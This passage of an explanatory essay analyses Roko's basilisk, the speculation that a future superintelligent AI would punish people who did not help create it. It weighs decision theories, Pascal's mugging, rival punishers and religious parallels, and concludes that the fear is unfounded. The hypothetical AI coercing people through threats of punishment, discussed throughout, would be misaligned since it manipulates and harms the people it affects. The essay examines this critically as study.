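| Both dare | −9 and −9 | −2 and −2 |
| One dares, the other swerves | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| Both swerve | 3 and 3 | 4 and 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This preserves the relative size of every gain and loss, so the players have the same reasons to dare or swerve as before, but a collision harms them much less.

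Such agreements must preserve these incentives, so they aren't always possible. An agreement can only multiply each player's payoffs by a positive number and add a fixed amount. Suppose two outcomes have different payoffs, and in each one neither player could gain without the other losing. Those payoffs then have to stay the same, which fixes the payoffs of every other outcome too, so nothing can improve. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that, in two-player games where the players can also commit to destroying some of their own gains, this kind of agreement is impossible whenever two such outcomes remain after removing clearly irrational moves.

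Armstrong's racketeer and house owner face this problem. If there is no threat, or if the owner pays $500, neither can gain without the other losing. These two outcomes fix both parties' utility scales, so an agreement of this kind cannot make the $200,000 attack less destructive. A surrogate goal avoids the difficulty because the owner's agent can care about burnt money even if the owner doesn't.

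Letting the players pay each other makes agreements possible in more games. In experiments on randomly generated games, it made agreements substantially more common and substantially increased how much they improved the outcomes. It would not help the racketeer and the owner, because no payment between them can make both better off than either of those two outcomes. Adding an outsider who bets on the result makes agreements possible in far more games, essentially all those where one side's gain is not always exactly the other's loss. These include the racketeer's game, because an attack hurts both sides. But he and the owner would need a binding contract with each other and with the outsider, and a racketeer could not realistically ask a court to enforce it.

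## Threats that nobody has made

Unlike kidnappers and ransomware gangs, Roko's AI did not exist in 2010 and had not told anyone what it wanted. Such a threat can naturally be called hypothetical, but people use that word for several different situations, and in some of them it makes good sense to act.

### Conditional, unspoken and imagined threats

A real threat can depend on an event that may never happen. Suppose a candidate for mayor tells local builders that, if she wins, firms that did not support her will lose their city contracts. She exists, she has made a demand, and winning would give her the power to carry out the threat. The builders can check the polls and find out how she treated opponents in her last job. If they think she is likely enough to win and follow through, they have a reason to support her before the election.

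A threat can also be real even if nobody has stated it. Suppose a gang has burned down three shops on a street after their owners refused to pay. A fourth owner may be acting reasonably if she sends money before the gang visits her. She has inferred the gang's plan from its past behaviour, and the gang may be counting on her to make that inference.

Autocrats benefit from the same kind of inference. Protect Democracy's *What is anticipatory obedience?* (2026) takes its title from historian Timothy Snyder's term for obeying an autocrat who has not yet made a direct threat. Snyder's *On Tyranny Excerpt* (2020) argues that people who do this are "teaching power what it can do". He writes that after the German elections of 1932 and the Czechoslovak elections of 1946, enough people volunteered their services that the Nazis and the communists realised they could move quickly to full regime change.

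Fear does not explain all of Snyder's examples. In Austria in 1938, people who were not Nazis joined in stealing Jewish property, and nobody had to threaten them. Snyder doesn't compare the countries in his examples with others where people refused to obey, so the examples support the claim that early obedience encourages rulers more strongly than the claim that refusal would have stopped them.

Someone who fears an imagined threat has to imagine the threatener, the demand and the punishment, so there is no mayor, gang or regime to investigate. Decision theorists call a supposed threat acausal if it is meant to work entirely through the target's prediction of the threatener, with no message or physical influence between them. The shop owner might stop paying after learning that the gang has broken up, but someone who fears an imagined AI can usually only recheck their own reasoning.

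### A movement that might take power

People can have good evidence about a punisher that has no power yet. Suppose a revolutionary movement has a 20% chance of taking over a country. A baker thinks that if it wins and she has given it nothing, there is a 50% chance it will seize her $50,000 bakery. Her expected loss from giving nothing is 0.2 × 0.5 × $50,000, or $5,000, so contributing $1,000 looks worthwhile if it would protect the bakery.

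If the movement fails, there may also be a 15% chance that officials of the present government will discover her contribution and seize the bakery themselves. That adds an expected loss of 0.8 × 0.15 × $50,000, or $6,000. Contributing would then cost her $7,000 in all, so she should keep her money. Either way, she is responding sensibly to people who exist and whose plans she can find out about.

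By the time the movement could punish the baker, punishing her would not change how much help it had received on the way to power. But it might still punish her to frighten new opponents, to take the bakery, or to get more contributions if it were still fighting a war.

*On the tendency of revolutions to devour their own children*, an economics paper about the French Revolution, develops this last possibility. Everyone who wants a revolution benefits from its success whether or not they take part, so each person has a reason to leave the risks to others. The paper argues that revolutionaries can overcome this by punishing whoever on their own side contributes least. In its model, each person's effort is

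γ/*N* + 2√*P*

where γ measures how much they value the revolution, *N* is the number of people and *P* is the size of the punishment. With 1,000 people, a γ of 100 and no punishment, each contributes 0.1 units of effort. A punishment of 1 raises that to 2.1. In a large movement, nearly all the effort in the model comes from people trying not to be the least committed.

The paper gives examples from the Terror. In September 1793 the National Convention decreed eight days in prison for any woman found without the revolutionary cockade, a badge worn on the hat or clothing, and imprisonment until the end of the war for a second offence. In January 1794 the secret police reported that some readers had cancelled their subscriptions to a newspaper for fear of looking like moderates, and were buying it from pedlars instead. The paper acknowledges that revolutionaries also killed one another in struggles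 for power. But it quotes the historian R. R. Palmer's observation that the retreat of the foreign armies strengthened the case for ending the Terror, which fits the idea that punishment was partly a way to get more help.

Roko also expected the least generous supporters to suffer. The French revolutionaries could punish people whose help they still needed, but Roko's AI could not punish anyone until the project had succeeded. An AI that already ran the world would no longer need that help, so it would need some other reason to punish people, which the basilisk argument is meant to provide.

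### The argument in six steps

The argument depends on six premises:

1. A very powerful AI will exist.
2. It would want people to have built it sooner.
3. People alive now can predict whether it would punish those who did not help.
4. Their predictions make it worthwhile for the AI to punish.
5. The AI would really punish them, instead of just letting them believe that it would.
6. Helping the AI is therefore their best response.

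In a simplified model, Alice lives now, and Bob is a computer program that will start running after it is too late to change where her money goes. Alice has Bob's complete source code and is certain that he will run. She can see from the code that he will do things she likes if she has left him $1,000, and things she dislikes as much as losing $10,000 if she has not. Bob does not exist yet and has sent no message, but Alice knows what he will do as surely as if he had written to her, so she has a reason to leave the money.

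Alice's side of this is straightforward, because her gift comes before Bob's decision and causes him to treat her well. Similarly, if an AI really were going to punish people who had not helped, helping could protect them in the ordinary way. Some critics of the basilisk are therefore mistaken when they say that an acausal threat can be ignored because nothing the target does could affect it. The difficulty is on Bob's side, because he decides whether to punish Alice after her money has arrived or failed to arrive.

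If Bob follows causal decision theory (CDT), he will not spend anything on punishing Alice. She can see this in his code and keep her money. If he follows a theory such as functional decision theory (FDT), he may treat "punish people who don't pay" as a policy that Alice will discover and respond to, because she works out his decision from his code before he makes it. If she is the kind of person who pays, the policy earns him $1,000.

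Unlike Alice, Roko's readers did not have the AI's source code or know whether the AI would exist. The argument applies to them only if each premise still holds under those conditions.

### Whether the AI would exist and want help

The argument depends on a very powerful AI, which may well exist one day, having a particular demand and a policy of punishing people who ignored it. Even believers disagree about the demand. Roko's AI wanted people to spend their money on reducing existential risk. In April 2026 a LessWrong user defended a newer version in which the AI simply wants to exist. The user concluded that a frightened person should speed up AI progress, or perhaps resign if they worked on AI safety, though Roko's AI might have punished someone for following that advice.

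The AI also might not want people to have built it sooner. A benevolent AI might wish it had arrived in time to save more lives, but it might equally wish its builders had taken longer and run fewer risks. An AI with other goals might well prefer an earlier start. But by the time it could prefer anything, its starting date would be fixed, and it could wish the date had been earlier without having any reason to punish people for the delay.

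### Whether anyone could predict its policy

In his fullest reply to the argument, in 2014, Yudkowsky wrote that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to set themselves up for this kind of blackmail even if they were trying to. Raemon's *Worrying less about acausal extortion* (2023) reproduces the reply for frightened LessWrong readers. It adds that simulating an AI in enough detail to make a specific deal with it would take a vastly bigger brain than a human's, and that vaguely imagining one does not count.

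Simulation may not be necessary, however. Critch (2023), in *Acausal normalcy*, argues that distant agents could reach agreements more cheaply by writing proofs about each other. He points to a result called Payor's lemma. If □*x* means "*x* is provable", the lemma says that anyone who can prove

□(□*x* → *x*) → *x*

can also prove *x*. Let *x* be the statement that two programs both cooperate. Suppose each program will cooperate once it can prove that a proof of their cooperation would lead them to cooperate. The lemma then shows that they do cooperate, although neither has simulated the other or sent it a message.

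Proofs about programs that have exact descriptions of each other are a good reason not to dismiss everything acausal as nonsense. But a person who fears the basilisk has no description of the AI from which to prove anything.

Defenders reply that people need to understand only one small part of the AI's reasoning. The LessWrong user who defended the argument in 2026 compared this to chess. Nobody can predict a strong chess program's exact moves, but anyone who knows the rules can predict that it will usually value a queen more than a pawn. Similarly, we might predict that an AI would want to exist even if we didn't understand the rest of its mind.

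The comparison with chess works only for the easy part of the prediction, that a superintelligence would want to exist. We know the rules of chess and have watched millions of games, but we have nothing similar for a superintelligence's decisions. Knowing that it would want to exist is also not enough to predict that it would punish people who did not help, just as knowing that a chess program values its queen is not enough to predict whether it will sacrifice the queen on move 30.

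### Whether punishing would gain it anything

The AI's punishment could not cause anyone to have helped it earlier, because the future does not affect the past. Under causal decision theory (CDT), the AI therefore has no reason to punish anyone for that purpose. Yudkowsky accepted in his 2014 reply that this conclusion does not follow under every decision theory, partly because of his own earlier work. Theories that let two agents cooperate because each can foresee the other's choice might also let an agent carry out a threat because somebody foresaw it.

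An AI that started out with CDT might rewrite itself so that it carries out its threats, but it would have no reason to include threats to people in its past. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* explains this limit with its retro blackmail problem, in which a researcher copies an agent's original source code before the agent can rewrite itself. If the agent cares only about what its actions cause, it sees no benefit in becoming an agent that refuses blackmail, because rewriting itself now won't alter the copy. Such agents prepare well only for problems that begin after they rewrite themselves. Roko's readers made their predictions before the AI existed, so an AI that rewrote itself for causal reasons would gain nothing by punishing them.

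A defender can answer that the AI might follow something like FDT from the beginning, or come to think it correct. That is possible, though an AI can understand a decision theory without following it, as people do. Even if the AI does follow such a theory, it still has to determine whether the people who feared punishment were responding to its actual policy.

Let *a* be the share of people who would help out of fear if the AI were going to punish, and *b* the share who would help out of fear if it were not. Suppose each of them gives something worth *D* to the AI, and punishing one person costs it *C*. Compared with never punishing anyone, a policy of punishing everyone who did not help is worth, per person,

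(*a* − *b*) × *D* − (1 − *a*) × *C*

Alice has Bob's code, so she pays if he would punish and keeps her money if he would not. That makes *a* 1 and *b* 0, and Bob gains the full $1,000. Suppose instead that 5% of the people who read about Roko's post are frightened enough to give $1,000. Readers see the same post whether or not a future AI will punish anyone, so *a* and *b* are both 5%. The policy brings in no extra money, so the AI loses by it even if punishing someone costs only a cent. If punishing someone costs $200, the AI loses an average of $190 per reader.

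The people who help out of fear do not show that the threat works. Defenders sometimes say that the AI would notice how many people the basilisk disturbs and conclude that punishing is effective, but those people would have been just as disturbed even if the AI were never going to punish them.

It is even possible for *a* to be smaller than *b*. People who were confident that an AI would torture them might try to stop anyone from building it, as Roko did when he argued against the design. An AI that wanted to exist would then do better if nobody expected it to punish them.

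### Whether it would carry out the threat

Yudkowsky compared the AI's temptation to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players can cooperate or defect. In a typical version, both get $10 if they cooperate and $1 if they defect, but a player who defects while the other cooperates gets $15 and leaves the other with nothing. Each player does best by defecting while the other cooperates in the belief that both will. Similarly, the AI does best if people help because they expect punishment, and it then avoids using resources to punish those who didn't help.

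To rule out an AI that only seems likely to punish, people would have to know the AI well enough to tell it from one that really would. Alice can tell the difference by reading all of Bob's code, but a person who is only imagining an AI has no code to read, and the AI would know that.

A reader of *Worrying less about acausal extortion* asked why the AI wouldn't punish people anyway, if doing so even slightly raised the chance that they would have helped. In the formula, if *a* were 5.1% and *b* were 5%, punishing would bring in an extra $1 per person, so an AI that could punish someone for ten cents would gain by doing so. A superintelligence might well need few resources to punish people, so the expense alone is not a decisive objection. But nobody has shown that *a* is larger than *b*, and if it isn't, punishing people wastes resources and brings in nothing.

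Roko's original AI had a further reason not to punish. It was supposed to pursue human values, and Yudkowsky thought it obvious that such an AI would not torture people for having heard an idea. Roko answered that a benevolent AI might accept the suffering of a few people to save many more. This answer is not absurd, since governments reason in a similar way when they imprison some people to deter others. But it justifies a punishment only if the punishment does good, and if *a* equals *b*, Roko's punishment would hurt people without saving anyone.

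Later versions avoid this conflict by making the AI indifferent to human welfare. Such an AI would have no moral objection to torture, but it would still gain nothing from it.

### Whether helping is the best response

Suppose the AI could tell who would give in and help it. It would then have a reason to threaten only those people. Fiona, who follows FDT, would refuse, as she refuses mechanical blackmail. Yudkowsky and Soares add that she would not want to switch to CDT just long enough to pay, because an agent that made such exceptions would receive more blackmail letters.

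Refusing the basilisk is easier than refusing that blackmailer, because nobody has sent a letter and no program is already running. Refusing only means giving nothing to an AI that has made no demand. Schwarz's objection about the $1 demand concerns someone who has already been blackmailed, so a person can accept it and still ignore the basilisk.

The argument's supporters could say that an AI might threaten everyone so that refusers lose their advantage. That would make sense for a blackmailer who could show people her commitment, but an AI that does not exist cannot do this. If people refuse anyway, it has committed itself to punishing them for no gain.

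### Many worlds and many simulations

*Is acausal extortion possible?*, a question posted on LessWrong, defends a different version that relies on enormous numbers of worlds and simulations instead of the prediction of one particular AI. The post argues that, on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome happens somewhere, so an extorter certainly exists. Even if it exists in only a tiny share of worlds, it could run so many simulations of people like you that you couldn't be sure you weren't in one.

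A reader replied in *Is acausal extortion possible* that we do not know that other possible worlds exist, let alone what is happening in them. The reader added that giving in now would only demonstrate "the power of human imagination". The questioner answered that they found many worlds convincing and were still worried.

The worry does not follow even if the other worlds are real. If every outcome happens somewhere, then every lottery ticket wins somewhere, but that does not make any ticket a good buy. How much weight the threat deserves depends on how much of reality contains an extorter with this demand, compared with extorters who want the opposite and simulators who would reward people for refusing. Nobody knows how to measure this. Simulations do not supply the missing motive either, because an extorter would gain from simulating and punishing people only if their decisions depended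 on whether it really did so.

### The 2026 defence

The LessWrong user who wrote in April 2026 argued that none of the usual objections to the basilisk was conclusive, but did not claim to have proved that the basilisk would exist. Several of the user's replies to those objections deserve an answer.

One objection is that rival AIs would make incompatible demands, so nobody could tell which to obey. The user replied that superintelligent AIs should be very good at coordinating and might agree on a single demand. They might, but people now would still have to guess what that demand was. AIs that could coordinate so well might also agree not to extort anyone, since carrying out threats is wasteful for everybody.

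Critch expects something like this. He thinks that if distant civilisations influence one another acausally, each will be dealing with many others at once, and general norms will matter more than bargains with any one of them. He suggests that a norm of respecting others' boundaries would be widely acceptable. The defender replied that such norms might protect only beings intelligent enough to help make them. People treat animals badly partly because animals cannot argue back, and superintelligent AIs might treat us the same way.

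That is a reasonable fear about how AIs might treat people in general, and Critch himself warns that AI systems would not automatically discover or obey such norms. But it does not support the basilisk argument. Farmers keep hens for their eggs, but they do not punish hens to influence what earlier hens did. If a creature is too simple to bargain with acausally, it is also too simple to threaten that way. If humans are like hens to the AI, it may neglect or exploit us, but it has no reason to punish us for failing to predict it.

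The defender also found it suspicious that people who reject the basilisk give so many different reasons. But the argument fails if any one of its six premises is false, so people can agree that it fails while disagreeing about which premise is weakest. The mere possibility that all the objections are wrong is not evidence that an AI will punish anyone. How to weigh a tiny probability of an enormous punishment is a separate problem, which arises for many threats besides this one.

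One commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* raised a more serious concern about the period after people have developed advanced AI. The commenter agreed that extortion between humans and AIs probably does not work, but worried that AIs might be able to read one another's code, as Alice reads Bob's. The objections based on human ignorance would then not protect them. This concern is a reason for researchers to study how AIs should respond to threats, but not a reason for anyone to help a future AI out of fear.

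### Reducing exposure, refusing and complying in advance

One way to prepare for a possible threatener gaining power is to keep less wealth within its reach. The baker could move $30,000 abroad, leaving $20,000 for the movement to seize and cutting her expected loss from $5,000 to $2,000. This would protect her whether the movement wants to punish non-supporters or just wants bakeries, and it would give the movement nothing.

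She could also adopt a policy of refusing and announce it. If the movement mainly wants money, it will have less reason to threaten her. The policy helps less if the movement wants to make an example of somebody, and refusing alone may even make her the target. If most of the town's shopkeepers refuse together, the movement gets little money and would have to close all their shops to carry out its threat.

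Complying in advance might protect a shopkeeper, but it strengthens the movement. Suppose 500 shopkeepers each send it $1,000, and the money raises its chance of winning from 20% to 30%. The expected loss of a shopkeeper who gave nothing then rises from $5,000 to $7,500. The movement also learns that people will pay before it asks, which is what Snyder means by teaching power what it can do.

The movement would exist even if no frightened shopkeeper ever paid, because it has supporters who want it to win. If nobody helps the imagined AI out of fear, however, *a* and *b* are both zero and the formula for the value of punishing reduces to −*C*, so the AI can only lose by punishing people. An AI might still exist for other reasons, but only people who comply in advance could give it this kind of reason to punish, and they would also be helping to build it.

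Reducing exposure to dangerous AI means trying to prevent anyone from building an AI that would torture people for any reason. This is ordinary safety work, and it would be worth doing even if nobody had ever thought of the basilisk. A person can refuse the basilisk without taking any action, because there is nobody to inform of the refusal.

### How much to worry

The case for worrying about the basilisk is very weak. Nobody has given a good reason to believe that any future AI would gain by punishing people who did not help to create it, and the argument also depends on several other doubtful claims. A person who has read about the basilisk does not need to donate, change jobs or work out a better refutation.

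Some people are still frightened. Raemon wrote in 2023 that LessWrong's moderators heard from a worried new user about once a month. Explanations rarely satisfied these people, because they thought of a special case that the last explanation had not covered. Raemon had the impression that many were caught in a loop in which studying the problem kept them anxious. Several people also told Critch that thinking about acausal trade had harmed the mental health of someone they knew. He blames the habit of concentrating on the worst imaginable bargains, and says he knows of no powerful danger in the subject that survives careful reasoning.

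People who worry about the basilisk often fear that they have already thought about the AI in too much detail. Yudkowsky's angry 2010 comment telling people not to think in detail about such blackmailers probably made this fear worse. But someone who has thought about the basilisk every day for a year still doesn't have the AI's source code, so they are no better able than anyone else to tell an AI that would punish them from one that wouldn't. The AI therefore has no more reason to punish them than to punish anyone else.

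Raemon suggests sleep, exercise, time with friends and finding something else interesting to think about, and recommends seeing a therapist or psychiatrist if the thoughts are intrusive and persistent. Raemon admitted that these were first guesses. Raemon also knew roughly 100 people who took acausal trade seriously as a subject and were not worried about extortion. One commenter added that a therapist can help someone who is anxious about acausal trade without understanding it.

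## Very unlikely punishments of enormous size

Someone can accept every objection to the basilisk argument and still feel uneasy, because the objections don't reduce the probability of punishment to zero and the imagined punishment is enormous. The usual rule for precautions multiplies the size of a loss by its probability, so a bad enough punishment seems to justify a $1,000 donation however unlikely the punishment is.

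Suppose the chance of punishment is 1 in 1,000,000, the punishment would be as bad as losing $1 trillion, and donating $1,000 would remove the danger. The expected loss from not donating is then $1,000,000, a thousand times the donation. If a sceptic argues the chance down to 1 in 100 million, the expected loss is still $10,000. A defender of the argument can also raise the expected loss by imagining a worse punishment, which is much easier than finding evidence for a higher probability.

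### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

The best-known argument of this kind is the wager of the seventeenth-century French mathematician Blaise Pascal. The Last Word on Nothing's *Redux*, a blog post about the basilisk, describes a version that includes hell. People who believe in God lose little if they are wrong, and people who don't believe lose nothing if they are right, but an unbeliever who is wrong goes to hell. If hell is infinitely bad, any nonzero chance of it gives an infinite expected loss, which outweighs any finite loss from believing.

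Yudkowsky described a finite version in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our world, which he says is a simulation, to kill 3^^^^3 people. In this notation, 3^^3 is 7,625,597,484,987, 3^^^3 is a tower of threes that many layers high, and 3^^^^3 is far larger still. Yudkowsky was worried about an AI that gave lower probabilities to hypotheses that took longer computer programs to describe. A very short program can specify 3^^^^3, so making the threat bigger barely lowers its probability. Such an AI might neglect everything on Earth for a tiny chance of saving 3^^^^3 people. Yudkowsky thought this absurd but could not satisfactorily explain the mistake.

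Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, replaced the threat with an offer. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day to Pascal. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep any promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger therefore promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days, an expected gain of 100 days, and Pascal hands over the wallet. Because the promised reward is finite, Pascal cannot blame the mathematics of infinity for this result.

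In both the basilisk and the wager, a supremely powerful being punishes people for not siding with it while they could still doubt that it existed. The basilisk also resembles Yudkowsky's mugging because the punishment can be finite and backs up a demand. Unlike both muggings, however, the basilisk has no mugger who says what he wants.

A LessWrong post, *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, suggests that a firm policy of ignoring blackmail solves Yudkowsky's version of Pascal's mugging, though not Bostrom's, which is an offer rather than a threat. That conclusion is premature, because even someone known to refuse runs some risk of being punished. If the punishment is a $1 trillion loss, refusing has a lower expected cost than paying $1,000 only if that risk is below one in a billion.

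### Rival punishers

Now add a second possible AI, which punishes people who did help. It might be a competitor of the AI they helped, or it might think that hurrying the arrival of superintelligence was reckless. Let *p* be the chance that some AI punishes the donor for not helping, and *q* the chance that one punishes the donor for helping. If either punishment is as bad as losing $1 trillion, donating is worth

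(*p* − *q*) × $1,000,000,000,000 − $1,000

| *p*, in millionths | *q*, in millionths | Value of donating |
|---|---|---|
| 1.000 | 1.000 | −$1,000 |
| 1.001 | 1.000 | $0 |
| 1.010 | 1.000 | +$9,000 |
| 1.000 | 1.010 | −$11,000 |

The donation breaks even when *p* is larger than *q* by one in a billion, which is only a thousandth of *p* itself. Anyone who says that a rival cancels out the threat therefore has to argue that *p* and *q* are within 0.1% of each other. A worse punishment requires a closer match. If the punishment is as bad as losing $1 quadrillion, the margin shrinks to one part in a million.

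Yudkowsky saw this difficulty in 2007. A familiar answer to Pascal's wager is that there are many possible gods, including one who admits only atheists to heaven, so it is easy to argue that the infinite rewards and punishments cancel. But an AI that worked out finite probabilities one by one would have no reason to find them exactly equal, and any small difference would determine everything it did.

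In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, Hiller and Hasan (2023) argue that the possible rewards for paying and for refusing balance out. They extend Bostrom's dialogue with a stranger who points out that somebody else in the alley might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss precisely because he refused. Pascal had overlooked this because the mugger had drawn his attention only to rewards for paying. For every outlandish reward for paying, he can think of an equally outlandish one for refusing. The stranger allows that one side may be likelier in some objective sense, but nothing Pascal knows gives him a reason to favour it.

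The mugger argues that he has given his word, and a commenter on Yudkowsky's post likewise argued that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Hiller and Hasan answer that the request itself is evidence against the mugger, because someone with such powers would have little need for a wallet. Suppose one ordinary crook in 1,000 would tell this story, but only one real wizard in a million would. Hearing it should make Pascal about a thousand times less confident that this man is a wizard. It should not make him less confident that there are silent wizards who might reward him for refusing.

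The case for balance is stronger with the basilisk, since no AI has made a threat or promise. A defender could reply that an AI is more likely to be glad than sorry that people built it, which would make *p* larger than *q*. But being glad of help is not a reason to punish those who gave none, and people tend to punish recklessness more readily than a failure to contribute. Roko's AI and the newer basilisk also make opposite demands on someone who works on AI safety. Nobody has evidence showing which probability is larger or by how much.

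Someone who always acts on expected losses could still spend years trying to resolve this ignorance. Suppose they think that *p* and *q* differ by 1 in 100 million but have no idea which is larger. They should keep their money for now, but finding out would be worth $4,500 on average, because half the time they would discover a donation worth $9,000. Nobody knows of any investigation that could answer the question, however, so the search is worth nothing.

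### Caps, thresholds and lower credence

Other replies change the calculation, and a real but rare disaster is a good test of them. Suppose engineers estimate that a dam has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing each year and that a failure would do $10 billion of damage. The expected loss is $100,000 a year. A yearly inspection that costs $20,000 and halves the chance of failure cuts the expected loss by $50,000, so the town should pay for it.

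One reply caps how much any harm can matter, which philosophers call bounded utility. If nothing can be worse than losing $500 million, a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of punishment is an expected loss of at most $500, so the donor keeps the $1,000. This works only if the cap is below $1 billion. A town that applied such a cap to the dam would value the inspection at less than $5,000 and cancel it.

Giving each person a separate cap avoids this result. If 50,000 residents would each lose $200,000, nobody's loss comes near the cap. There is also plausibly a limit to how badly one life can go. However, Yudkowsky's mugger threatens other people, and separate caps don't limit the total harm. Capping the total has troubling results near the cap. Suppose a million deaths count as 99% of the worst possible outcome and a billion deaths as 99.9%. A gamble with a 99% chance of a billion deaths and a 1% chance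 of none then scores 98.9%, which ranks it as better than a million deaths for certain.

Another reply treats every probability below some threshold as zero. With a threshold of 1 in 500,000, the donor ignores the basilisk and the town still inspects the dam. But the chance that the dam fails on any given day is only about 1 in 36.5 million, so a town that considered each day separately would never inspect it. The same problem arises in Hiller and Hasan's mugger example. Pascal may fear that the mugger is about to knock him out, but the chance of a blow in any particular quadrillionth of a second is negligible.

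The natural answer is to add up the risks across days or moments before applying the threshold. This requires a rule about which risks to add, since a frightened donor could also add up the risks from every AI that might punish people for not helping. A threshold also ignores small risks that matter when many people take them. If a million drivers each run a one-in-a-million risk of killing somebody, they will kill one person on average.

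Hiller and Hasan agree with the philosophers Yoaav Isaacs and Hayden Wilkinson that it is irrational to ignore a probability merely because it is small. They would ignore one only if an equally likely opposite possibility balances it. Stepping away from the mugger makes a blow less likely at every moment, and Pascal has no matching reason to think it makes one more likely, so he should step away. By the same test, the risk of a dam collapsing should not be ignored, because inspecting the dam does not make it just as likely to collapse for some other reason.

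Bostrom's Pascal first gives the mugger a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming back with 100 livres, but a much lower chance of coming back with 20,000. *Counting on numbers* (Baumann 2009) notes that the mugger never objects to this. If Pascal's credence falls at least as fast as the promised sum grows, promising more doesn't help the mugger. A donor could similarly put the chance of a punishment as bad as losing $*x* at 100/*x*, which makes the expected loss $100 however large *x* is.

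Hiller and Hasan test this too. Their Pascal says that his chance of getting *x* days of bliss is

1 / (10⁶ × (*x* + 1,000))

which keeps the expected reward below a millionth of a day. The mugger then announces that 2ˣ of his colleagues are silently making the same promise. The expected reward now has no limit, so Pascal switches to a formula that shrinks faster. He admits that he has no independent reason for the new formula, and that he chose it because it lets him keep his wallet.

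A better reason to distrust large numbers is that liars can name any figure, while honest people can promise only what they can deliver, so a huge figure is some evidence of a lie. That doesn't show that the probability of the claim being true must fall exactly as fast as the figure rises. A rule that guaranteed this would make some truths impossible to learn, since no evidence a human being could collect would convince someone that 3^^^^3 lives depended on them, even if they did. This distrust doesn't weaken the case for inspecting the dam, because the engineers estimated the damage from what stands downstream, and nobody inflated it to make up for a low probability.

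### Fanaticism

In philosophy, "fanaticism" is the view that a tiny chance of a sufficiently enormous gain is better than a guaranteed modest gain, and that a tiny chance of a sufficiently enormous loss is worse than a guaranteed modest loss. A chain of comparisons shows that every way of avoiding this view has a drawback.

A 90% chance of ten days of severe pain looks worse than one day for certain, and an 81% chance of 100 days looks worse again. Each step makes the pain last ten times as long and lowers its probability by only a tenth. After 132 steps, the chance is below 1 in 1,000,000 and the pain would last 10¹³² days. If every step made things worse, people should accept a certain day of severe pain to avoid this remote chance. Anyone who denies this has to hold either that at some step the longer pain did not make up for the slightly smaller chance, as caps and thresholds imply, or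 that a series of changes for the worse can end up no worse than it began.

Fanaticism can arise without any appeal to wizards. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2021), a stranger in a pub asks Pascal's descendant to buy him a pint, citing plausible facts about humanity's long-term future. Balfour argues that expected utility theory, which ranks choices by their average value, would have us devote even our smallest decisions to people who may live long after us. Hiller and Hasan accept the theory but reject this conclusion. They think some of these tiny effects have equally likely opposites, though they leave the details for later work.

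The dam differs from the basilisk however this dispute is settled. The inspection is worth the cost as long as the yearly chance of failure is above 1 in 250,000, so the engineers' estimate can be more than twice the true figure without changing the decision. The engineers can also check their estimate against the condition of the concrete and the history of similar dams. The decision about the basilisk can change if one made-up probability is off by a tenth of a percent. The starting figure of 1 in 1,000,000 is also arbitrary. Roko's estimate of about 1 in 500 would give an expected loss of $2 billion, while a chance of one in a trillion would give $1. In Russell's *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022), a friend advises Pascal to allow for such mistakes in his own expected utilities.

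The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Pascal's mugging* points out that the comparison requires a very small probability as well as high stakes. People sometimes misuse it to dismiss anything with high stakes, but it doesn't apply to a donor who has evidence for a 5% chance of an AI disaster.

### Hell as a threat

Religious thinkers considered enormous, uncertain punishments long before anyone imagined a punishing AI, and they disagree about whether hell is a threat. A preacher who describes hell is giving a warning if sinners bring damnation on themselves by turning away from God. But if God made hell partly to deter sin, hell meets Nozick's condition for a threat.

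Gillham (2020), in *Threats, Coercion, and Willingness to Damn*, examines the view that God uses hell to deter sin but that nobody ever goes there. He concludes that hell would be a threat on Nozick's account, because damnation is far worse than anyone should normally expect, but not on Frankfurt's, because it is not unfair to ask people to avoid sin. Gillham adds that a perfect God might make threats for people's own good, as a loving father who has tried everything else might threaten to have his heroin-addicted child imprisoned. The comparison is less convincing for an eternal hell, since a father who threatened endless torture would not seem loving.

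In "Coercion and the Hiddenness of God", a reply to the argument that a loving God would have made his existence obvious, the philosopher Michael Murray asked how strongly such a threat compels people. As Spiegel (2024) explains in *Philosophy of Religion, Session 11, Divine Hiddenness*, Murray holds that a threat compels people more if the harm is worse (its "strength") and if they expect the harm to follow a refusal (its "imminence"), and less if they care little about their own safety ("wantonness"). Imminence includes how likely the punishment is, how soon it would come and how clear the threat is.

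No threat is stronger than eternal damnation. Murray argues that if God's existence were obvious, most people would be like the victim of an armed robber, with no reasonable choice except to obey, and their good behaviour would not be their own achievement. God could not fix this by making people careless of their own safety, since caring about it is a virtue. *One Kind of Response to Divine Hiddenness* (2013) reproduces a passage in which Murray concludes that God leaves people free by making the threat "epistemically ambiguous".

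Lovering (2004), in *Divine Hiddenness and Inculpable Ignorance*, objects that God's hiding has a similar drawback. Some people reasonably conclude that there is no God and therefore no right or wrong, and they cannot build a good character if they never mean to do good. Spiegel replies that conscience could teach them right from wrong without proof of God. Olsen (2016), in *Examining Objections to the Problem of Divine Hiddenness*, asks why the Bible describes God revealing himself to certain people if he needs to stay hidden.

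Murray's argument also conflicts with the reasoning behind the wager. If people multiplied an infinite punishment by its probability, making the threat less clear would not reduce the pressure on them, because any chance of an infinite loss is an infinite expected loss. Murray has to assume that doubt weakens even an unlimited threat. This is plausible as a description of people, and Gillham observes that many who believe in hell sin anyway.

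By Murray's measure, the basilisk should compel hardly anyone, however much they value their own safety. Its punishment would be terrible, but it is very unlikely, far off and unannounced. Murray's God stays hidden to avoid forcing people to obey, whereas an AI that wanted to force them would do best to make its threat unmistakable.

### The basilisk as implicit religion

The anthropologist Beth Singler has studied the basilisk's likeness to religious arguments. In *Don't Read This Post* (2016), she asks how forums such as LessWrong separate the religious from the secular, leaving aside whether Roko's argument works. Members of these forums aim to perfect human reasoning and often treat religion as its opposite. Yet in the version of the basilisk she describes, a supremely powerful being punishes people after their deaths by recreating them as perfect simulations. In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*,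 she treats the expectation of such a being as implicit religion, meaning commitments that take a religious form among people who may not call them religious.

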